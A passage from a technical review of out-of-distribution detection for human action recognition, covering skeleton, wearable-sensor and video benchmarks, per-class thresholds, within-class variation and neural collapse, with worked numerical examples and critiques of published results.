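A skeleton sequence replaces pixels with the positions of body joints. In NTU-RGB+D, a widely used dataset of recorded actions, each frame has three-dimensional coordinates for 25 joints on up to two people. This removes the background and clothing, but also anything the person is holding.

Networks for skeletons usually treat the joints as a graph and compute F = AXΘ, where X contains the joint features, A contains the strength of the link between each pair of joints, and Θ contains learned weights. Each joint's new feature therefore combines the features of the joints linked to it.

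Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Skeleton-OOD*, start from an existing network of this kind. They apply ASH, which prunes small activations, during training instead of afterwards, and join the pruned feature to the original so that the classifier can use both. They also give the classifier an extra output for "unknown", although no training clip has that label, and add a penalty to the loss:

α · max(0, E(x) − m)², where E(x) is the negative of the energy score, α = 0.1 and m = −25.

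The penalty applies to any known clip whose energy score is below 25. Ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the logits, but the penalty sets a lower limit on it.

The table compares the variant they recommend with the maximum softmax probability. All values are percentages.

| Known and unknown classes from | Softmax AUROC | Softmax FPR95 | Skeleton-OOD AUROC | Skeleton-OOD FPR95 |
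|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-RGB+D 60 (5 of 60 classes unknown) | 84.3 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 52.7 |
| NTU-RGB+D 120 (10 of 120 unknown) | 86.9 | 59.7 | 86.4 | 60.6 |
| Kinetics-400 (33 of 400 unknown) | 46.3 | 92.8 | 50.4 | 90.6 |

The method clearly lowers FPR95 on the smallest set and makes little difference on the others. Much of the gain comes from the extra output, since FPR95 on NTU-RGB+D 60 was 64.2% without it. Xu and colleagues report that average AUROC on this set rose by 43.48%, but this is a relative increase over six baselines that don't include the softmax score. Two of the six are far below chance. Skeleton-OOD's AUROC, averaged over its three variants, is 1.3 percentage points higher than that of softmax.

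On Kinetics-400, detection is close to chance because the classifier is only 26.2% accurate. Xu and colleagues point out that many Kinetics actions involve objects, which skeletons leave out, and that the extracted skeletons include the eyes but lack a waist joint. The NTU results may also be too favorable to every method. The known test clips are a random tenth of the known data, so they probably show the same performers as the training clips, and we can learn little from them about how the methods handle people with other builds or ways of moving.

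### Wearable sensors

Wearable sensors usually measure movement with an accelerometer and a gyroscope. For *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues recorded about 40 hours of 19 activities with one device on the lower back and one on the forearm. They cut the recordings into ten-second windows and tested on people who were not in the training data.

Their classifier arranges the activities in a tree by repeatedly merging those with the most similar average features. It then classifies a window through a series of two-way choices and uses the average entropy of the choices along the predicted path as a score for how likely the window is to be unknown. They left out each activity in turn and treated it as the unknown. AUROC ranged from 89.8% for dragging a heavy bag down to 29.5% for running, with walking at 52.4%. Running windows usually had lower entropy than windows of the known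 activities.

One reason may be that McCarthy and colleagues deliberately included variation within the dataset's classes, and "stairs" covers both walking and running on stairs. When running is left out of the known classes, the stair classes still contain something very similar to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a k-nearest-neighbours score with the same extractor design reached 61.4% on running, and OpenNet, an open-set method with its own training loss, reached 73.1%.

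Longer windows also seem to improve detection. For three of the activities, average AUROC was 68.1% with five-second windows and 77.4% with ten-second windows, although the ten-second windows were also used with a larger network. McCarthy and colleagues cite earlier work by Boyer and colleagues that found standard detectors ineffective on wearable data.

In this field, "out-of-distribution" often refers to covariate shift alone. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) uses the term for known activities recorded from a new person, body position or dataset, or at a new time. Its benchmark of 16 methods on six datasets tests whether a classifier still works under those changes, not whether it detects a new activity.

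### Recordings without marked actions

Someone had cut the running clip to begin and end with the action. In continuous video, a system must also find when actions occur and separate unknown actions from background, where nothing relevant happens.

Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2024), in *Uncertainty-Guided Appearance-Motion Association Network for Out-of-Distribution Action Detection*, use objects to help with this. High jump and long jump involve similar movement, but one has a bar and the other a sandpit. Their network finds the objects in every frame and builds two graphs of the relations between them, one from appearance and one from motion. An attention module combines the two. For each proposed action, the network then outputs an "actionness" a, which measures whether any action is taking place, and an uncertainty u, which falls as evidence about the known classes accumulates. The decision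 rule is:

- unknown action if a > 0.5 and u > 0.6
- known action if a > 0.5 and u ≤ 0.6
- background otherwise.

When both the known and unknown sports came from THUMOS14, a set of untrimmed videos, the network had an AUROC of 80.3%, compared with 54.7% for softmax and 78.3% for OpenTAL, an earlier method that also combines uncertainty with actionness. When the unknowns came from ActivityNet, another video collection, the network led OpenTAL by only 0.3 points. OpenTAL therefore achieved most of the improvement over softmax without the object graphs. Removing the graphs or the attention module lowered AUROC on THUMOS14 to about 75%, below OpenTAL, so both parts help this network but may not be necessary in general.

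Diarization systems for speech mark when each speaker talks, even if the speaker is new. *Audio Diarization* (2026) applies this idea to sound events of any class. Such a system finds an unfamiliar sound and its timing without deciding whether the class is known. A detector could then compute an OOD score for each event instead of for a long recording in which the event takes up a small part.

### What varies within a class

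Each way of preparing a clip removes some variation within a class and leaves, or adds, other kinds.

| Input | Main sources of variation within a class |
|---|---|
| Video frames | viewpoint, background, lighting, appearance and pose of the actor, size in the frame |
| Optical flow | speed, camera movement, viewpoint, distance from the camera |
| Sound | microphone, distance, room echo, overlapping sounds |
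| Skeletons | body proportions, style of movement, viewpoint, errors in joint positions |
| Wearable sensors | person, position on the body, device, changes over time |

Some of these changes have a simple form. A microphone that responds weakly to high frequencies lowers the same rows of a logarithmic spectrogram by a constant amount in every recording. Two runners with identical joint angles but different leg lengths have different joint coordinates. Dividing the coordinates by torso length corrects for overall size but not for proportions. A change of background has no such form, so a network has to learn from examples to ignore it.

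### The composition of MultiOOD

MultiOOD combines five datasets with 85,543 clips in total. Dong and colleagues divided the classes for the near-OOD tests at random.

| Dataset | Clips | Classes | Content | Sound | Near-OOD split (known/unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAC | 3,381 | 7 | humans, animals and cartoon figures | yes | – |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 4,871 | 8 | kitchen tasks from a head-mounted camera | yes | 4/4 |
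| HMDB51 | 6,766 | 51 | films and YouTube | no | 25/26 |
| UCF101 | 13,320 | 101 | YouTube | no | 50/51 |
| Kinetics-600 (subset) | 57,205 | 229 | YouTube | yes | 129/100 |

The far-OOD tests use HMDB51 or Kinetics-600 as the known dataset and draw unknowns from each of the other four datasets. Eight HMDB51 classes, including eating, drinking and running, also occur in EPIC-Kitchens or HAC, so Dong and colleagues remove them when HMDB51 is the known dataset, leaving 43. When Kinetics-600 is the known dataset, they remove 11 classes from UCF101, leaving 90. They chose the 229 Kinetics classes to avoid overlap with the other datasets, so they remove no more of these.

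UCF101 varies widely in viewpoint, camera movement, lighting and background. The kitchen clips all come from the same participant, one of 32 in EPIC-Kitchens, so the actor and the room hardly change. Their classes are still broad, because each is a verb, such as "put", "take" or "open", that applies to many objects.

### Pretraining on the "unknown" classes

The video extractors are pretrained, but papers on MultiOOD report different pretraining data. Dong et al. and Doorenbos et al. use SlowFast weights trained on Kinetics-400 for both frames and optical flow. For DPU, Li et al. report using frozen weights trained on Kinetics-600.

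Either choice raises a problem when Kinetics also supplies the unknown clips, because pretraining uses labels to teach the network to tell Kinetics actions apart. If the weights come from Kinetics-600, all 100 "unknown" classes in the Kinetics near-OOD test were labelled classes during pretraining. Kinetics-400 reduces the overlap but probably doesn't remove it, since 368 of its 400 classes are unchanged in Kinetics-600, and 100 classes drawn at random from Kinetics-600 would include about 61 of them. The classifier on top has no label for these actions, but the extractor may already give each one its own region of the feature space, which an action absent from pretraining would not have.

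This overlap probably makes detection look easier than it would be in use, though perhaps not for every score. An unknown action that appeared in pretraining may produce strong activations and high logits, so a score based on logits could wrongly rate the clip as known. The MultiOOD paper doesn't discuss the overlap, and its results don't show how large the effect is. With HMDB51 as the known set, the energy score had an FPR95 of 33.0% on unknown clips from Kinetics, 44.9% on UCF101 and 33.0% on HAC. Kinetics was easier than UCF101, as expected if the overlap helps detection, but no easier than HAC. UCF101 isn't a clean control, though, because it shares actions such as archery and bowling with Kinetics-400.

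Comparisons between methods are safer than the absolute figures if the methods use the same weights. It is unclear whether DPU and its baselines do. For the Kinetics test with all three modalities, Li and colleagues list an energy baseline with an FPR95 of 66.42%, an AUROC of 76.60% and an accuracy of 80.33%, exactly the values in the MultiOOD paper. They may have copied the baseline, in which case it may use Kinetics-400 weights while their own method uses Kinetics-600 weights. Or they may have used the same weights for both and named the wrong dataset. A cleaner test would pretrain the extractor on data with every unknown class removed and compare the results with those from the usual weights.

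## Why does variation within a class weaken the scores?

A detector usually compares the scores of all classes with one threshold. If members of one class lie much further from their mean than members of another, no single threshold suits both. A mean also describes a class poorly if the class consists of separate groups. In addition, a detector can mistake an unusual member of a known class for an unknown input.

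### One threshold for unequal classes

Suppose the feature is a single number. Class A has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, class B has one with mean 20 and standard deviation 3, and the two classes are equally common. The detector measures an input's distance to the nearer mean and accepts the input if that distance is below a cutoff t. To accept 95% of known inputs, t must satisfy

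½·P(|Z| < t) + ½·P(|Z| < t/3) = 0.95,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is about 4.93. At this cutoff the detector accepts practically every member of A but only 90% of B.

An unknown class centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lie four of A's standard deviations from A's mean, where A has almost no members. The detector would still accept about 97% of the unknown class, because the spread of B has pushed the cutoff out to 4.93.

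The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help here because its shared covariance pools the two variances into (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and divides every squared distance by 5, which leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation of the class it is measured from does change the ranking. The cutoff then becomes 1.96 standard deviations for both classes, or a raw distance of 1.96 for A and 5.88 for B. The table compares the two rules and adds a second unknown class centred on 24, which is as far from B's mean as the first unknown class is from A's.

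| | One cutoff on the raw distance | Distance divided by the class's own spread |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A accepted | 100% | 95% |
| Members of B accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Unknowns around −4 accepted | 97% | 0% |
| Unknowns around 24 accepted | 97% | 100% |
| AUROC, unknowns around −4 | 91% | 100% |
| AUROC, unknowns around 24 | 91% | 81% |

Scaling removes the unknowns near the compact class but worsens detection near the broad one, B. Rejecting 97% of the unknowns around 24 would require lowering B's cutoff to about 3.06, which would also reject 31% of B's genuine members. B and these unknowns overlap in this feature, so only a different feature could separate them.

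Real networks produce such overlaps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a small network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. It reached 95% accuracy, but the features of an unknown class still overlapped heavily with those of a known one, because the features it had learned for separating the three classes were not enough to recognise a fourth.

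The first column also shows that AUROC can be good even when the threshold is useless. AUROC is 91% because most known inputs lie closer to a mean than the unknowns do, but the cutoff that keeps 95% of known inputs also accepts nearly all the unknowns.

### An unknown between two groups

A class might have half its members around −5 and half around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. Treadmill runners in a gym and sprinters on a track might form two such groups. The class mean is 0, where the class has no members. An unknown input at 0 is at distance zero from the mean, so it gets the best possible score, while a typical member of the class is at distance 5.

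The cutoff that keeps 95% of this class is about 6.64, so the detector accepts everything in the gap between the groups. For unknowns clustered tightly around 0, AUROC is practically 0%, far worse than guessing. Dividing by the class's standard deviation (about 5.1) doesn't change this, because it shrinks the distances of members and unknowns by the same factor.

Scores based on logits do somewhat better. A logit is a linear function of the feature, so a point halfway between the groups gets the average of the logits at the two group centres. Its score looks ordinary for the class, though it doesn't exceed that of every genuine member. The k-nearest-neighbours score usually detects the gap between the groups, and so would a distance score with a separate prototype for each group.

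*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example of this problem in microscope images of mouse liver. The network labels each pixel as healthy tissue or as one of several known abnormalities, such as necrosis. The unknowns are individual dying cells (apoptosis) and faults in staining or processing. Graf and colleagues tested seven detectors. One of them, KL-Matching, compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. It missed 98% of the unknown pixels, the worst result of the seven. They suspect that the classes are too mixed for an average to describe them, and that some unknowns resemble known classes too closely. They didn't test either explanation separately.

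### Rare members that look unknown

A classifier may have been trained on few examples of a rare variant of a class, so it often gives such inputs lower logits or splits the probability between classes. Their features may also lie far from the class mean. In either case the score falls, even though the input belongs to a known class.

A detector can reject every clip of one kind within a known class without the usual measures showing it. Suppose clips of people running on treadmills make up 4% of the known clips and all score below the threshold. The detector can reject all of them and still meet its target of accepting 95% of known clips. If treadmill clips later make up 30% of the known clips, it will reject at least 30% of known clips, even if no unknown actions appear.

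In the liver images, for example, healthy cells that store little glycogen look denser and pinker than most of the healthy cells in the training set. When Graf and colleagues sorted healthy tissue by score, tissue low in glycogen and cells squeezed together at the tissue edge had the lowest scores. In a separate toxicology study, the detector marked part of a healthy sample as unknown for the same reason.

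Graf and colleagues say flagging these cells is not an error, because the cells differ from most of the training data. Video benchmarks, which use the class rule, would count it as a false alarm. A pathologist might find the flag useful, but users would probably be annoyed by a system that sent every treadmill runner to a human reviewer.

### Separate thresholds

The simplest way to correct for unequal spreads is to give each class its own threshold. The classifier first picks a class, and the detector then compares the score with that class's threshold, which is set to accept, say, 95% of the known inputs that the classifier assigns to the class. In the example with A and B, this gives the same result as dividing by each class's spread.

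A separate threshold for each class changes the size of the region that the detector accepts around the class mean, while a separate covariance matrix also changes its shape. But the matrix is much harder to estimate when feature vectors are long. For a feature with 2,000 entries, it contains about two million distinct numbers, and HMDB51 has on average only 133 clips per class. A threshold, or a single measure of spread, adds just one number per class.

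*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured how much acceptance rates vary between classes under a shared threshold, using seven image classifiers. With the highest logit as the score and a target acceptance rate of 95%, an ImageNet classifier accepted from 72.9% to 100% of the images assigned to each class. Separate thresholds for each class narrowed the range to 90.0–94.9%. On traffic signs, a shared threshold on the k-nearest-neighbours score accepted only 32.5% of one class.

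Guarrera and colleagues probably overstate how evenly separate thresholds accept images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, they report acceptance rates with a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points between classes. With 1,000 test images per class, chance alone should produce about 0.7 points of variation if the thresholds were set on other images. The thresholds therefore appear to have been set on the test images themselves. This doesn't affect the finding that a shared threshold accepts classes unevenly, though that unevenness can have causes other than spread within classes, such as some classes being easier to confuse.

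Their main concern was a change in how common each class is. In the earlier example, a shared threshold rejects about 10% of B and almost none of A. If B grows from half to 80% of the known inputs, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%. Separate thresholds, each set to reject 5% of its own class, would keep the rate at 5% whatever the mix.

When each class has its own threshold, a broad class gets a looser one, which lets in more of the unknowns near it. On ImageNet, the share of unknown images that the highest-logit detector missed rose from 57% to 65%. On CIFAR-100, the share fell slightly for one of the two networks, from 73% to 71%. Per-class thresholds would probably help where the unknowns mostly resemble compact classes and hurt where they resemble broad ones.

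Graf and colleagues scored each input by the Mahalanobis distance from its normalised features to the mean of the predicted class. The scores of the known abnormalities were distributed very differently from those of healthy tissue, so a shared threshold that suited healthy tissue rejected many of the abnormalities.

| Mahalanobis distance on liver images | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
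|---|---|---|
| Known abnormalities labelled unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Unknowns labelled as a known abnormality | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Unknowns labelled healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |

Separate thresholds were the better choice for this task. The most important requirement is to avoid classifying abnormal tissue as healthy, and the system hardly ever did so with either kind of threshold. Known abnormalities are also likely to be more common than unknown ones. The same figures might lead to a different choice for a video system whose main purpose is to detect new actions. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Graf and colleagues tuned the acceptance level for each method, to 98.6% for the shared threshold and 99.6% for the separate ones.

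Small classes are another difficulty, as Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. If a video researcher holds out a tenth of HMDB51 to set thresholds, each class has about 13 clips. Rejecting even one clip rejects 8% of the class, so a 95% threshold depends entirely on the lowest-scoring clip or two. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) addresses scarce training examples. Because some classes are more diverse than others, its method learns a threshold for each class by modelling that class's scores with a normal distribution.

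A separate threshold for each class does not help when a class contains two groups, because the accepted region still covers the gap between them. It can also exclude rare members of the class. A threshold that accepts 95% of running clips can still reject every treadmill clip if those clips make up no more than 5% of the class.

### Results on video

MultiOOD doesn't report the spread of each class's features, so its results can only suggest whether these problems matter for video. The table shows Dong and colleagues' near-OOD results from video frames and optical flow with ordinary training. The last three columns are percentages.

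| Dataset | Known classes | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Energy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 50 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| HMDB51 | 25 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Kinetics-600 | 129 | 80.1 | 35.8 | 75.5 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 4 | 71.5 | 43.0 | 68.3 |

Visible variety within a class is a poor guide to how well a score will perform. The very varied UCF101 has the best Mahalanobis result, while the kitchen clips, which all show one person, have one of the worst. Unknowns that fall between the groups of a mixed class would explain why AUROC drops below 50%, but these results don't show that varied classes are the cause.

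The k-nearest-neighbours score, which can handle a class with several groups, reached 74.6% on Kinetics-600 and 63.6% on the kitchen clips. This fits the idea that class means are the problem, but it also fits the explanation based on feature length, because the standard k-nearest-neighbours score normalises the features and the Mahalanobis distance in these tests did not. Training also affects the scores. When Dong and colleagues added a loss that makes the video and flow classifiers' predictions differ for the wrong classes, the Mahalanobis AUROC on Kinetics-600 rose from 35.8% to 50.7% with the same actions and clips.

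Far unknowns show a similar gap between datasets. The energy score's average FPR95 was 29.7% with HMDB51 as the known data and 62.0% with Kinetics-600. The two averages cover partly different unknowns, but the gap remains on the two unknown datasets that both tests use in full. On the kitchen clips, FPR95 was 8.1% with HMDB51 and 43.7% with Kinetics-600. On HAC, the set of humans, animals and cartoon figures, it was 33.0% and 61.5%.

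Several differences besides variation within classes could produce this gap:

- **Number of classes.** HMDB51 has 43 known classes in this test and Kinetics-600 has 229. Dong and colleagues note that image detectors also tend to do better on datasets with fewer classes.
- **Accuracy.** The classifier labelled 87.2% of known HMDB51 clips correctly but only 73.1% of known Kinetics clips. In the near-OOD table, the energy score's AUROC falls in the same order as accuracy. Varied classes may themselves lower accuracy, so this could be one of the ways in which variation does its damage.
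- **Recording conditions.** HMDB51 mixes films with YouTube clips, while the Kinetics clips all come from YouTube. The known and unknown recordings may therefore differ more visibly in one test than in the other.
- **Pretraining.** The extractors had already learned from Kinetics-400, which overlaps much more with Kinetics-600 than with HMDB51.

There is a theoretical reason to take the number of classes seriously. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, analyse a case with k known classes of identical spread. Every class mean is at distance α from the centre of the unknowns and √2·α from every other class mean. Each class adds to an input's score, and A(γ) is the average amount it adds for inputs centred at distance γ from its mean. The average gap between known and unknown scores is then

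D = A(0) + (k − 1)·A(√2·α) − k·A(α).

A(γ) falls as γ grows, so each extra class raises the scores of the unknowns more than those of the knowns, and D shrinks as k increases. Detection gets harder here even though the spread of each class stays the same. But the number of classes can't fully explain the video results, because the energy score did worst on the kitchen data, which has only four known classes.

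Detection results also depend on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers. With the hardest unknowns excluded, the particular pairing of classifier and detector accounts for 33% of the variance in AUROC, and the kind of unknown accounts for 7%. A bad result for one score on one video network is therefore weak evidence about the dataset.

### Attempts to isolate variation

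No published study appears to vary only the spread within classes. A dataset with each action filmed from several cameras would allow such a test. One network could train on a single view of each action and another on the same number of clips divided among the views, with the same actions, extractor and unknowns for both. The closest experiments use still images and change the labels.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, trained two networks on 100 of the dog breeds in ImageNet. For the first, they merged all 100 breeds into a single "dog" class and added 99 classes of other things. For the second, they kept the 100 breeds as separate classes. They then tested how well each network could tell the known breeds from 26 new ones.

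| Score (AUROC on new breeds) | Breeds merged | Breeds separate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% |

Merging the breeds reduced detection to chance. But the other 99 classes were present in only one of the two networks, so variation within the dog class wasn't the only difference between them. The merged network also may not have failed, since a husky is a dog and a detector for the class "dog" should arguably accept a breed it has never seen.

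The experiment also shows that a broad label doesn't always produce widely spread features. In the merged network, all the dogs formed one cluster, with the new breeds mixed in. Long and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model. In this model, the differences between class means, μ_i − μ_j, span at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes, and a trained classifier stops responding to anything outside that space. Once "dog" is a single class, the differences between breeds mostly fall outside that space. Training has then removed the differences that would reveal the new breeds, which is a separate problem from a loose threshold.

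In a second comparison, Long and colleagues kept the same images but replaced the ImageNet labels with broader parent categories and retrained the network. Detection became worse overall, even though the broader labels meant fewer classes, which should have made detection easier according to Morteza and Li's model. This is therefore better evidence that broad classes harm detection, although the broader labels also gave the network less information to learn from.

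Compact classes have problems of their own. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how much of the total variance in a network's features lies within classes:

ρ = tr(Σ_within) / tr(Σ_within + Σ_between).

Here Σ_within is the average covariance inside the classes, Σ_between is the covariance of the class means, and tr adds up the variances along all directions. They trained networks on eight specialised image datasets, such as tissue samples and satellite photographs. On five of them, ρ was at most 0.07. It reached 0.77 on images of waste and 0.90 on images of rocks, whose classes look far more varied.

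A shared threshold can fail even when ρ is low. In the example with classes A and B, the variance within classes averages 5 and the variance between them is 100, so ρ is only about 0.05. Because ρ averages over the classes, it doesn't reflect their difference in spread, which causes the shared threshold to accept the unknowns around −4.

Yang and colleagues also argue that very compact features cause a different failure. When the images in each class look alike, training keeps the few feature directions that separate the classes and suppresses the rest, including those that would reveal an image from an entirely different source. On these specialised datasets, ordinary networks sometimes accepted more than half of these outside images at the usual 95% threshold.

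## Should training compress a class, keep its variety or split it?

Training can pull all clips of a class such as running towards one point in feature space, preserve the differences between them, or gather them around several points. Compression produces tight classes with clear borders, while keeping variety preserves details that might reveal an unknown. Splitting is meant to provide some of both benefits. Published results support each approach, but they are mostly on still images and rarely use the same score.

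### Neural collapse

Ordinary training already compresses classes. If it continues long after the network labels every training example correctly, the features approach a regular arrangement that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and named neural collapse. It has four parts:

- The features of a class converge on the class mean, so within-class variation in the training data shrinks towards zero.
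- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of these centred means is −1/(C − 1). For running, skipping and eating, it is −1/2, so the three means form an equilateral triangle. Running is then as far from skipping as it is from eating, although it looks much more like skipping.

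If training collapsed each class to a single point, the training clips of every class would have the same spread, zero, and one distance threshold would suit them all. New clips from a varied class may still land some way from the class mean, however. The training loss also doesn't control where clips from an unknown class, such as swimming, land, and they could land on the mean for running.

### Collapse in the last layers

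Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps a network detect new classes but makes its features less useful for learning them afterwards. They therefore use different layers for the two tasks. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, trains with an extra loss that keeps features apart:

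L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖ẑ_n − ẑ_i‖,

where ẑ_n is the normalised feature of the n-th image in a batch of N. This loss grows without limit as two features meet, so a class can't shrink to a point. After the encoder comes a projector, two layers with fixed weights that have the same regular geometry as collapsed class means.

Three networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and the energy score was tested on eight other image datasets. In the table, a lower spread means stronger collapse. The last column shows the error of a small classifier that learns the new classes from the same features.

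| Network and layer | Spread within classes | FPR95 | Error on learning the new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-T, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-T, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer detects unknowns better, but this pattern does not hold across networks. A VGG17 with ordinary training had a spread of 0.77, far more collapsed than the encoder in the table, yet its FPR95 was worse (94.9% against 87.6%). The same happened with ResNet18. A projector with one fixed layer instead of two was slightly more collapsed (0.375), and its FPR95 was 87.4%. Something besides collapse must explain much of the gain.

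The ordinary networks are also a weak baseline, since random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%. Harun and colleagues trained all their models with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below one and discourages large gaps between logits. The smoothing may have hurt the energy score in particular.

### Distances to all the class means

MahaVar, which adds a bonus for varied class distances to Mahalanobis++, makes use of collapse without causing it. Kim and Yoon define it as

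S(x) = −min_c d_c + α·Var_c(d_c),

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the normalised feature to the mean of class c, and the variance runs over all the classes.

The triangle shows what the variance adds. If its three means have length one, the squared distance between any two is 3. The table uses ordinary squared distances and features of length one.

| Feature | Squared distances to the three means | Smallest | Variance |
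|---|---|---|---|
| Running clip at its class mean | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown between running and skipping | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unknown at right angles to all three means | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The unknown between running and skipping has the same variance as the known clip, so only the smallest distance can distinguish them. In this idealised arrangement, the variance depends only on how much of the feature lies in the plane of the class means, so it measures much the same thing as the residual in ViM and can't help detect an unknown that lies entirely in that plane.

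Variation within a class weakens the guarantee that Kim and Yoon prove. If members of a class lie up to ε from their mean, the guaranteed variance in the triangle example is 2(1 − ε)². At ε = 0.5, the guaranteed variance is 0.5, a quarter of the value for a collapsed class.

The variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. Adding it to the distance raised AUROC by about 1.2 points on two networks and by 0.3 on a third, ViT-B. Kim and Yoon suggest that ViT-B gained less because it has too few dimensions. The regular arrangement of C class means needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and ViT-B has only 768 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The weight α also needs careful tuning, since raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 on ResNet-50 cut the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%.

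### Keeping the differences between clips

The case for variety in video comes from Cen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enlarging Instance-specific and Class-specific Information for Open-set Action Recognition*. They divide the information that a feature z carries about a clip x with label y into two parts:

I(x; z) = I(x; z | y) + I(z; y).

The first part is instance-specific and distinguishes one running clip from another, while the second is class-specific and distinguishes running from eating. Either part might show that a clip is unknown, but the classification loss rewards only the class-specific part. Cen and colleagues also draw on information bottleneck theory, which holds that training keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards the rest.

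This argument shows that compression can discard useful information, but not how much of the discarded information is useful. The colour of a runner's shirt is instance-specific too, and keeping it could lead a detector to flag an unusually dressed runner as unknown.

Their method starts from a loss that pulls each normalised feature z towards the prototype k_y of its class:

L = −log [ exp(z·k_y/τ) / Σ_c exp(z·k_c/τ) ].

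For the correct class, the method replaces the similarity z·k_y between a feature z and its prototype k_y with 1 − |z·k_y − s|. This is largest when the similarity equals a target s below one. With s = 0.8, the ideal feature is at an angle of about 37° to its prototype.

The change did little by itself, because training moved the prototypes and left the clips as tightly packed as before. Cen and colleagues therefore added terms that compare clips with one another, pushing clips of different classes apart and holding clips of the same class at the target similarity.

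A further term treats a copy of the clip with its frames shuffled as another clip of the same class, again with a target similarity below one. The copy looks almost the same as the original, so the network must use the order of events to tell them apart. This addresses an error in which the unknown actions "chew" and "smile" were mistaken for the known actions "apply lipstick" and "apply eye makeup", because a face fills most of the frame in all four.

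The table shows the effect of each step with UCF101 as the known data and HMDB51 as the unknown. All rows use the same video network, trained from scratch.

| Training | Variance within classes | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prototype loss | 0.0015 | 81.0% | 52.5% | 72.4% |
| Target similarity of 0.8 | 0.0016 | 81.8% | 52.3% | 72.3% |
| Also pushing other classes' clips away | 0.0022 | 82.6% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
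| Also holding same-class clips apart | 0.0023 | 83.4% | 51.3% | 72.3% |
| Also shuffled clips | 0.0016 | 86.4% | 41.8% | 77.2% |

Variety helps a little here, raising AUROC by 2.5 points with no change in accuracy, but FPR95 barely moves. The shuffled clips bring a larger gain and return the variance almost to its starting value. Most of the improvement in FPR95 therefore came with tighter classes and a more accurate classifier.

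Cen and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no strict relation" between variance and detection. Lowering the target similarity helped until it reached 0.8, but lowering it further hurt. In a run without shuffled clips, training from epoch 200 to epoch 400 tightened the features and raised both AUROC, from 75.1% to 82.9%, and test accuracy, from 68.4% to 73.3%. By epoch 400 the network labelled all the training clips correctly but still misclassified more than a quarter of the test clips. Further training tightened the features more but improved neither accuracy nor AUROC.

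Their best evidence for instance-specific information comes from changing the length of the feature vector. As the vector grew from 16 to 128 entries, accuracy stayed about the same but AUROC kept rising. The extra entries apparently held information that wasn't needed to tell the known classes apart.

The full system did well against other methods both with and without pretraining. With Kinetics-400 weights, its FPR95 on HMDB51 was 23.2%, compared with 28.6% for the softmax baseline. Kinetics-400 may already contain the unknown actions, so Cen and colleagues (2023) also trained the system from scratch, which avoids the overlap problem in MultiOOD. Trained this way, it had an FPR95 of 41.7%, compared with 50.7% for the best other method. Their appendices report gains on two further video networks, I3D and SlowFast, and describe how eight overlapping classes were found and removed from HMDB51.

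The unknowns in all these tests come from other datasets, so they are far-OOD. It is unclear whether the same training helps detect new actions from the same dataset, where the detector can't use differences in recording conditions.

### The directions that training suppresses

Yang and colleagues argue that very compact features lead detectors to miss unknowns from other sources, because training suppresses the feature directions that would reveal them. By the same reasoning, a network trained only on kitchen video from head-mounted cameras could lose its sensitivity to viewpoint.

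The suppressed directions don't disappear completely. Yang and colleagues split each feature into a part inside the class subspace, which contains the main differences between classes, and a part outside it. In 38 of 40 training runs, unknown images had a larger outside part on average than known ones. But this part is small, and distances inside the class subspace outweigh it.

Their remedy uses a teacher, the frozen image network DINOv2, which learned without labels from a broad collection of images. They take the teacher's features, remove the directions that separate the known classes, and train the new network to predict what is left while it also learns to classify. The teacher is used only during training. On images from other sources, the average FPR95 fell by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points for k-nearest neighbours, and classification accuracy stayed about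 the same.

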